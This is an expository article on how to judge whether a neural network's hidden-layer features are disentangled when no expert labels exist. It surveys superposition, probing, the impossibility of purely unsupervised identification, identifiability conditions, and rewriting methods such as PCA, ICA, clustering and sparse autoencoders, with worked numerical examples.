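# Evaluating whether hidden-layer features of neural networks are disentangled when no expert labels exist

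## Hidden layers, features and what disentangled means

A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic operations to turn an input (such as a photograph, a sentence or a robot's sensor readings) into an output (such as a category, the next word or a motor command). Engineers choose the training procedure, but training determines the numbers inside the network, and these have no labels. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the numbers represent. Part of their work is testing whether a representation is disentangled, meaning that each internal number, or each number in some transformed version of them, carries one property of the input and no others. This test is at least well posed when an expert has listed the properties in advance, but usually no such list exists.

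A neural network computes in layers. Each unit of a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −3 and constant 0.5 receives the numbers 2 and 1, computes a sum of −0.5, and outputs 0. Hidden layers are the ones between input and output. The numbers that a hidden layer produces for one input are its activations, and "raw activations" are these numbers before any further transformation. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for every input. In the geometric picture of *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), these activations are a point in a 512-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron.

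Those axes deserve attention where the numbers come straight out of the non-linear function, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word "neuron" for these numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the function acts on each number separately, which distinguishes the axes from other directions and gives training some incentive to line up meaningful properties with single neurons. Elsewhere in a network, where no such function is applied, one could rotate all the axes and undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The network would behave the same, but its individual numbers would be entirely different.

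### Why one neuron often answers to several things

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing and are usually called monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so no single name usefully describes them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model studied in the paper, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

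The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, but this does little harm if only a few properties are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks, one of which represented five properties in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

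Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this explanation of polysemantic neurons remains a hypothesis for large language models. There are other possible causes, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest, a rotation, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two properties each have their own neuron and the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, but the two directions remain at right angles and no information is lost.

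Bricken and colleagues add a case in which training favours neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. Suppose a network with a single neuron, which is either on or off, must predict the next word for four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated kinds, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

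How to separate mixed features depends on why they are mixed. If the axes are only rotated, rotating them back is enough, and the list of features stays the same length. Superposition requires a list with many more features than the layer has units.

### Factors, features and a small example

"Feature" has several meanings in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is used for single neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a more basic confusion, in which people use "feature" both for something inside the model and for what it represents in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

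A *factor* is a property of the input that varies independently in the process that generated the data. A *feature* is one coordinate of a representation, either an original neuron or a coordinate produced by a method that rewrites the representation. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects what the network does with it. That definition has merits, but an evaluation should test for these properties rather than assume them in the definition of a feature.

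Suppose each picture in a simple collection shows a square or a circle (shape 0 or 1) that is small, medium or large (size 1 to 3) and sits on the left, in the middle or on the right (position 1 to 3). These three factors give 18 possible pictures. One representation gives each factor its own feature. Another has three features that are sums of factors: M1 is shape plus size, M2 is size plus position, and M3 is shape plus position.

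| Picture | Disentangled: shape, size, position | Entangled: M1, M2, M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small square, left | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Small circle, left | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Medium square, left | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Small square, middle | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |

M1 has the value 2 for both the small circle and the medium square, so M1 alone does not determine shape or size. Changing the square into a circle changes two features instead of one. The entangled list still contains all the information, since (M1 + M3 − M2)/2 gives the shape and similar sums give the other two factors, so a later layer could work from either list. The practical difference appears when features are examined one at a time, because a threshold on a single feature can separate squares from circles in the disentangled list but not in the entangled one.

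A representation is disentangled when each feature responds to one factor and only a few features encode each factor. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) call the first property modularity and the second compactness. They add explicitness, meaning that one can recover the factors in full, and both lists in the table are perfectly explicit. The definition allows a few features per factor because one is sometimes not enough. A single number for an angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, whereas a sine and a cosine together vary smoothly.

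Real factors also do not always vary independently. Carbonneau and colleagues note that in a set of fruit photographs, type and colour are different concepts, but colour depends statistically on type. A feature that responds to both may therefore represent the data accurately, and a low score for that feature partly reflects the choice of factors.

The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a layer of 256 neurons from the image classifier AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise kinds of places, and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched some neuron. When they applied a random rotation to the layer, the count fell by 80 per cent. A network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same answers, so accuracy cannot be used to judge whether single features are readable.

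### Separate, meaningful, used

Discussions of "good" features tend to conflate whether the features are separate from one another, whether they mean something to a person, and whether the network uses them. An ideal feature would meet all three criteria, but a feature can easily meet some and not others.

In the entangled list above, later layers can use every number even though the features are not separate. A network that only has to name the shape might hold position in a clean, understandable feature that no later layer uses. Separate features may also mean nothing to people. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, has found a chemical structure that people do not yet understand. Barez and colleagues likewise count something as a concept even if no natural description of it exists.

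Most evidence on meaning comes from *probes*, simple models that researchers train to predict something from a representation, to find out what information is easy to extract from it. If a weighted sum of the activations predicts whether a sentence is in the past tense, the representation contains information about tense.

A probe can be too simple or too flexible. A linear probe can miss information that is present in the layer. Shi and colleagues analyse two on/off properties that share one number, the first minus the second. The best linear probe explains half of the variance of each, however rare they are. Adding a ReLU raises this to about 99 per cent for properties present in one input in a hundred. A very flexible probe can compute the property itself, so its success may not reflect what the layer represents. Barez and colleagues recommend also training the probe on random labels as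 a control. Only the margin by which it does better on the real labels counts in favour of the representation.

Neither precaution shows that the network uses what the probe has found. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of a network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units, which compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* without error, but that unit has no effect on the output.

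In trained networks, too, what a probe can read from a layer may differ from what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but swapping in activations from another picture no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps did change the answer, but probes recovered little. Probe results are therefore hard to correct, because they can be wrong in both directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of these parts predict how people categorise it.

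One popular method for rewriting activations is the sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct them from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), features that are interpretable and reconstruct the activations well may still have no causal role.

### Do and Tran's three properties

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, state their own division in terms of information theory. The main quantity is mutual information, *I*(*a*, *b*), which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Entropy, *H*, measures that uncertainty. Here *x* is the input, *z*ᵢ is one feature and *y*ₖ is one concept that a person has defined.

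*Informativeness* is *I*(*x*, *z*ᵢ), the amount that a feature tells about the input. Pure noise scores zero.

Two features are *separable* when they share no information about the input, so the sum of their separate information about it, *I*(*x*, *z*ᵢ) + *I*(*x*, *z*ⱼ), equals the information they carry together. Full independence is a stronger condition that requires *I*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) = 0. The entangled picture features are not independent, because M1 and M3 both rise when a square becomes a circle, so the value of one gives information about the other.

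*Interpretability* requires *I*(*z*ᵢ, *y*ₖ) = *H*(*z*ᵢ) = *H*(*y*ₖ), so the feature and the concept determine each other. Do and Tran allow partial interpretability, in which the feature determines the concept but also contains other information. They call a feature fully disentangled with respect to a concept only if it is interpretable and independent of all other features.

The picture example shows why informativeness is not enough on its own. If all 18 pictures are equally common, the clean shape feature carries exactly one bit about the picture. M1, which mixes shape and size, carries about 1.9 bits, so ranking features by informativeness would put the mixed feature first.

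The split into informativeness, separability and interpretability only partly matches the three questions. Separability answers the question about separation, and interpretability answers the question about meaning, though only for concepts that someone has supplied. Informativeness does not answer the question about use, because it relates a feature to the data and does not measure whether later layers use the feature. Do and Tran define numerical scores for all three properties, and those for informativeness and separability need no list of concepts. This is a large practical advantage, but they note that informative and independent features need not be interpretable.

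### Labels that experts give and labels that tasks supply

An *expert label* is a knowledgeable person's statement of which factors are present in an input or what a feature means. A *task label* is the class or value that a dataset already supplies for prediction. Every training picture for the place classifier in Bau and colleagues' experiment had a task label, a scene category such as "kitchen", but these labels do not show that one of the classifier's neurons detects lamps.

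Bau and colleagues needed a second, quite different collection of pictures to name the neurons, and they assembled it from five existing datasets. In most of the pictures, people had marked objects, parts and materials down to the pixel. Bau and colleagues then compared the region where a neuron was most active with the marked region for each of 1,197 concepts. They acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it matches a sensible concept that is not in the collection.

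The labels for a probe can be biological markers or demographic attributes, for example, and need not be the labels used to train the network, according to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025).

Expert labels are scarce partly because they take so much work to make. Outlining every lamp, leg and patch of wood in a picture takes much longer than assigning the picture one category. There can also be a great many features to label. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into sets of 512 to 131,072 features. At a minute per feature, labeling the largest set would take one person more than a year of full-time work, for a single layer of a very small model.

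A person might also fail to identify what a neuron represents. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most excited each neuron in a network. In the first layer, the raters agreed with an earlier human description for only 57 of the 96 neurons.

When the concepts themselves are unknown, as in the protein case, money cannot buy expert labels because there is no expert to ask. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. If they are right, no set of expert labels could be the only correct one, however much time and money went into it.

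Researchers work around the gap, usually in several steps. They record the activations of a hidden layer over many inputs and rewrite them as a list of features that they hope are separate. Then they either compute a score directly from the features or fit a simple downstream model to them. This model is often a decision tree, which reaches its answer by a series of yes-or-no tests.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) studies the neurons of small robot controllers without changing them. It extracts a decision tree for each neuron and measures how much the neuron's response varies among situations that follow the same path through the tree.

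The last step, and the easiest to leave out, is to check the score itself. This check is needed because, as Shi and colleagues report, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

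## Why unlabelled data alone cannot identify the right features

Suppose a collection of pictures shows grey discs that differ only in size, *z*₁, and brightness, *z*₂, both measured from their average. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, *u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2. The coordinate *u* rises when a disc becomes larger and brighter, and *v* rises when it becomes smaller and brighter. Most people would call size and brightness the real factors and *u* and *v* mixtures of them.

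The pictures contain no evidence for this preference. Both *u* and *v* have variance 1, and their covariance is (var *z*₂ − var *z*₁)/2 = 0, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. Their joint distribution is the same as that of *z*₁ and *z*₂, because the probability density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, which a rotation doesn't change. A drawing program could take *u* and *v* as inputs, convert them back with *z*₁ = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*u* + *v*)/√2, and draw the same discs with the same frequencies as a program that takes size and brightness. No statistic of the pictures can distinguish the two programs, however many pictures there are.

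### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that for any list of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations produce a new list with exactly the same joint distribution, in which every new coordinate depends on every old factor. The problem therefore extends beyond cases like two independent standard Gaussians, whose points form a round cloud.

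The proof builds these transformations explicitly. For example, two factors might be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.5 and 0.9 in one picture.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, the share of cases with a lower value. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution was. The example already has this form, so its values stay the same.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The values become 0 and 1.28.
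3. Rotate the result so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones. A turn of 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and the two coordinates remain independent Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1. The values become 0.82 and 0.82.

If the first factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second stays at 0.9, the new pair moves from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.86, 0.77), so changing one factor changes both coordinates. But across the whole collection, the new pair is uniform on the square, just like the old one.

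Suppose a method that sees only the pictures finds features that match the original factors perfectly. A different process, starting from a transformed version of those factors, can produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, and relative to that process the same features are completely entangled. Nothing in the pictures shows which process is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that more unlabelled data would not help. With labels, by contrast, even a simple classifier that copies the answer of the nearest known examples keeps improving towards the best possible result as the data grow.

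The same reasoning applies to label-free scores. A score computed only from the pictures and the features is the same under both processes, even though the features are right under only one of them.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible data-generating process, but a method could still succeed on particular data. The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also point out that real processes may have structure that a method can exploit. To do so, the method needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. If that preference doesn't fit the data, the method will consistently settle on the wrong answer. The right preference was hard to find in practice, and across more than 12,000 trained models, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled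 ones without labels.

### Rotating a trained network

The analogous question for a trained network is whether its own axes are special. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activation space of a layer of AlexNet. If understandable concepts lie in most directions of that space, the rotation should produce different concept detectors but about as many of them, whereas the number should fall if training has placed the concepts on the neurons' own axes. The rotation removed 80 per cent of the layer's concept detectors.

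The result depends on what counts as a detector. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of all picture locations. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the picture, marked the area above that level, and compared it with the area people had labelled with a concept. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, taken over the whole dataset. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. Neurons with the same best concept counted once towards the number of "unique detectors". The 0.04 threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8 per cent of their surface. Other thresholds changed the counts, but Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results stayed the same.

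They also applied the rotation in small steps, and the number of unique detectors fell as the angle grew. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the network trained on places, which started with more detectors.

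In principle, the rotation leaves the layer's discriminative power intact. To check whether a network could also learn from rotated activations, the longer study froze the lower layers of a network with 50.3 per cent accuracy and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones, so only the labelled pictures revealed the difference between the two representations.

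This experiment supports the view that training aligns concepts with neurons, at least in image networks of this kind, plausibly because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) provides further evidence without using concept labels. It compared image networks that differed only in their random seed and found that their neurons matched significantly better along the original axes than along rotated ones.

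The effect is weaker in language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) studied the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. No non-linear function acts on single coordinates of this stream. Its axes were still somewhat special, in that they carried more relevant information than random directions, but they were much further from the best possible alignment than the axes of image networks. An axis can be special in this sense and still respond to several concepts.

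### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

Features are *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions together determine them up to order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions for this in an existing layer. It assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of the true factors, a strong restriction that rules out the curved transformations in the impossibility proof.

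If the factors are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the layer, principal component analysis recovers them, because it looks for uncorrelated directions at right angles. In the disc example, giving size a variance of 4 makes the covariance of *u* and *v* equal to −1.5, which shows that they are mixtures. But Leemann and colleagues think networks are unlikely to store factors at right angles.

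Independent component analysis allows directions that are not at right angles, but it requires the factors to be fully independent, and at most one may be Gaussian. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 show why it works. Their values fill a square, which becomes a diamond when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The new coordinates, *u* and *v*, are uncorrelated but dependent, because *v* must be 0 when *u* is at its maximum, at a corner of the diamond. Independent component analysis therefore rules out these axes.

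Real factors are often dependent. Leemann and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. Explaining this error requires separating darkness from the lantern, even though the two often occur together in the training pictures.

### Separate effects on the input

Another kind of assumption concerns how each factor changes the input, and it allows factors to be correlated. Under *disjoint mechanisms*, small changes in different factors alter non-overlapping sets of pixels in any given input. Leemann and colleagues proved that one can then recover the factors by finding directions in the layer that are sensitive to non-overlapping sets of pixels, provided the layer keeps all the factors and ignores changes in the input that no factor could cause.

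A weaker version, *independent mechanisms*, lets the effects overlap but requires them to be perpendicular, meaning that their products at each pixel sum to zero. Moving a disc slightly to the right on a black background darkens its left edge and lightens its right edge, while raising its brightness lightens both, so the products cancel. This condition is not always enough, because if one factor controls the left half of the sky and another the right half, always with equal strength, then "upper sky" and "lower sky" fit just as well. To rule out such alternatives, the relative strength of the effects has to differ between at least two pictures.

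On artificial images built to satisfy one condition and violate the other, independent component analysis and the disjoint-mechanisms method each recovered the factors perfectly only where the theory predicted. Both did less well on a trained classifier. Leemann and colleagues measured the results with DCI, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the discovered directions and the true factors match one to one. When the factors were uncorrelated, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and the disjoint-mechanisms method 0.37. When two colours were clearly correlated, they scored 0.31 and 0.39. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy the conditions strictly.

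*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) extended this approach to non-linear mixtures. It proved that the factors have a unique solution if their effects are perpendicular and their values can be combined freely, under a further technical condition on how the effects interact. Perpendicular effects alone are not enough. For example, the position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by its distances along two sides or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects everywhere, but only the first allows every combination of values, because the ball can be as far from the centre as a corner is at only four angles. Factors that combine freely may still be correlated. Temperature usually falls with altitude, but a heated room on a mountain is possible.

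Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with known factors. Models with and without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to the true factors. They present this as a challenge to the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because the impossibility theorem concerns arbitrary processes, while the proof by Simon and colleagues covers only processes that meet its conditions.

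### Sparsity

The results for existing layers assume as many factors as dimensions, so they do not apply to superposition, where a layer represents more factors than it has dimensions. Work on superposition usually assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few factors are present in any one input.

The classical condition for a unique combination uses the *spark* of a list of directions, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with non-zero weights equals zero. If two different combinations of at most *m* directions gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero. This cannot happen if the spark is greater than 2*m*, so the combination is then unique. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, five directions share two dimensions. Any two are independent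 and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. The activations therefore identify the property when only one is present, but a point produced by two properties can also come from a different pair.

This guarantee assumes that the directions are known, but a sparse autoencoder must also learn them. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a proof that the spark condition holds when a sparse autoencoder with a fixed number of active features reconstructs the activations exactly. Trained autoencoders leave some error, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether their directions satisfy such conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery for features that do not reinforce one another and are so rare that almost no input contains more than one.

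Rarity is not enough to identify properties that occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate two features that always appear together. Suppose that beaks and feathers appear only together in some collection of pictures. A single "beak and feathers" feature then rebuilds the activations as well as two separate features, and it is sparser because one feature is active instead of two.

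### What survives weaker assumptions

Researchers can rarely verify any of these assumptions, and most guarantees fail when the data violate them even slightly. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what one can still recover when the factors may be dependent and the mixture non-linear. They prove a guarantee about groups of factors. For example, suppose the lighting in a scene affects both a lamp and a table, while the lamp's shape affects only the lamp's pixels and the table's colour only the table's. The theorem guarantees that the recovered features for the lighting do not mix with those for the lamp's shape or the table's colour.

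The guarantee requires factors that can take any value, a sufficiently non-linear process, and a model with as few connections between features and pixels as the true process. The last requirement excludes the harmful rotations. A rotation that mixed lighting with the lamp's shape would add a connection, because the table's pixels would depend on both mixtures instead of on lighting alone. But if the lighting has both a hue and a strength, and both affect every pixel, the theorem does not separate them, so they can still be mixed with each other, as in the example of the rotated discs.

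Full recovery is possible when the pattern of connections varies enough to put each factor in its own group. Zheng and colleagues stress that almost every factor may still affect almost every pixel, as long as the patterns differ somewhere.

They also compared two sparsity penalties by adding each to three existing methods and testing on three image collections with known factors. Penalizing the number of connections gave the highest average DCI in eight of nine comparisons. Penalizing the size of the features, similar to the penalty common in sparse autoencoders, lowered the average in seven of nine. Each average comes from only three seeds, and many of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The models also had far fewer features than sparse autoencoders do.

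## Methods that rewrite a trained hidden layer as separate features

A rewriting method uses the recorded activations of one hidden layer, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, and leaves the network unchanged. It learns a list of directions in activation space, called a dictionary, and a rule that gives every input a value for each direction. These values are the new features. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine the right dictionary, so each method needs an assumption about what separate features look like.

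### Principal and independent component analysis

Principal component analysis assumes that features are uncorrelated and at right angles to each other. It subtracts each neuron's average and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many directions as neurons. A feature's value is the activation's position along its direction.

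Suppose a layer of two neurons produces the activations (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for four inputs. Both neurons are non-zero for every input, and each has a variance of 2.5. Principal component analysis replaces them with two new features. The first is measured along the direction of greatest variance, (0.71, 0.71), and has the values 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0. The second is measured along (0.71, −0.71) and has the values 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41. The new features have variances of 4 and 1, and only one of them is non-zero for each input. If their variances were equal, every direction would have the same variance, and the method could not single out these two.

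Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, tested principal component analysis and three related methods on StyleGAN 2, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. They fed in many random inputs, recorded an internal layer's activations, kept the leading directions, and described each generated picture by its position along them. They then trained another network to predict these positions from a picture, so that they could also get features for real photographs. In most settings, the results were competitive on common disentanglement scores with models trained with a disentanglement penalty. This approach avoids choosing the strength of such a penalty.

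Independent component analysis assumes that the features are fully independent, not just uncorrelated. It commonly starts from the principal components and rescales each to variance 1. The rescaled components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so only a rotation is left to choose. The method picks the rotation whose features have distributions least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves.

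Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, is one measure of how far the feature is from Gaussian. It equals 3 for a Gaussian, 1.8 for a uniform distribution, and 2.4 for an equally weighted sum of two independent uniform features. Independent component analysis therefore rotates the axes until the kurtosis is as far from 3 as possible. Every rotation of Gaussian factors has kurtosis 3, so the method allows at most one Gaussian factor.

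Principal component analysis and standard independent component analysis produce at most as many features as the layer has neurons, so they cannot undo superposition.

### Clustering activations into directions

Clustering assumes that inputs sharing a concept produce activations that point in similar directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, applied K-means to a 256-neuron layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. The algorithm starts with K directions and assigns each activation to the direction closest to it in angle. It then replaces each direction with the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. K can be larger than the number of neurons.

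Klindt and colleagues scored each direction by the visual similarity of the five pictures that lay furthest along it, using a measure they had checked against human judgements. The clustered directions scored higher than the neurons, the principal and independent components, and a sparse autoencoder of a 2022 design. The mean score was −0.0159 for clustering and −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units, so only their order is meaningful. Clustered directions also outscored neurons in untrained networks, so the advantage need not come from anything the network has learned.

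The bigger difficulty is that a coherent group of inputs can combine several factors. For example, splitting the collection of squares and circles in three sizes and three positions into 18 clusters could put each picture in its own cluster. Each cluster would be uniform, but none would represent shape, size or position alone.

### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder relies on the sparsity assumption. It converts each activation vector into a list of feature values, most of them zero, that is usually much longer than the vector.

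Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best sparse list of feature values separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues worried that such a search might be powerful enough to find features that the network could not access. An autoencoder computes the list in one step, much as a layer of the network would, and scales easily to very large datasets.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a common form of the method. The encoder computes the value of feature *i* for an activation vector *x*:

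*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and *c*ᵢ is a constant. The decoder then adds up the feature directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its value, plus a fixed vector *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average over the inputs:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because training could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature value and doubling the length of every direction.

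In a simple example, a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three features. The activation vector is (3, 4), *b* is zero and λ is 1.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Constant | Sum for (3, 4) | Value after ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | −2, 1 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.125 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only feature 3 is active, with a value of 4.5, so the reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The reconstruction error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. A value of 5 would have reconstructed the vector exactly but given a loss of 5. The penalty therefore makes active features systematically too small, which is called shrinkage.

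Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations.

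Many features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

### Choosing the strongest features: top-k

The top-k autoencoder enforces sparsity without an L1 penalty by keeping only the *k* largest feature values for each input after the ReLU and setting the others to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error, usually plus a small extra term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In the example above, with *k* = 1, feature 3 could take the value 5 and the reconstruction would be exact.

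Top-k autoencoders, which keep only the *k* strongest features for each input, repair shrinkage and reduce the number of dead features. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained top-k autoencoders with 8,192 features on the outputs of three image models and found at most about 200 dead features in any of the standard versions. They describe top-k as a now-standard variant with weaknesses. The number *k* is arbitrary, and reconstruction gets worse if one later keeps more or fewer features than in training. Features just below the cut also receive no training signal from the reconstruction for that input, so nothing discourages them from responding moderately to many unrelated images.

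Jacquier and colleagues tried two penalties applied before the selection. One reduces the values of features that are not selected. The other is the sum of the feature values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a single feature is active, and 7/5 = 1.4 for two features with values 3 and 4. Its square, 1.96, is roughly the number of features that contribute substantially. Multiplying all the values by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty does not cause shrinkage in the way the L1 penalty does.

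In almost every comparison, both penalties raised the average similarity of the pictures that most strongly activate a feature, with little or no loss of reconstruction quality. The ratio penalty also made the autoencoder less sensitive to the value of *k*, though it tended to leave more features dead.

### Composition, splitting and absorption

A reconstruction with a low loss can use the wrong features. In the small dictionary, suppose that direction 1 stands for red, direction 2 stands for triangle, and (3, 4) is the activation for a red triangle. Features 1 and 2 with the values 3 and 4 would reconstruct it perfectly and represent colour and shape separately, but the penalty alone would be 7. Shrinking these values lowers the total loss to 6.5 at best. Using only feature 3, which stands for "red triangle", gives a loss of 4.75, so training pushes the model towards that solution.

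*Feature composition* occurs when a sparse autoencoder merges two properties into one combined feature, which brings back the kind of mixing that the rewriting was supposed to remove. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen even if the network treats the two properties as independent. Sparsity encourages the merging, including in a top-k autoencoder, where a combined feature uses one of the *k* places instead of two.

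*Feature splitting* occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, a feature for punctuation marks may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new feature is easy to understand, but the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general, a concept the network may use.

Splitting one feature into several can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a language model's first layer for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. To detect splits, they trained probes on the best feature, the best two features, and so on, and counted a split whenever an additional feature clearly improved the probe's prediction of the first letter. The main drawback here is that "starts with L" is divided between two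 features.

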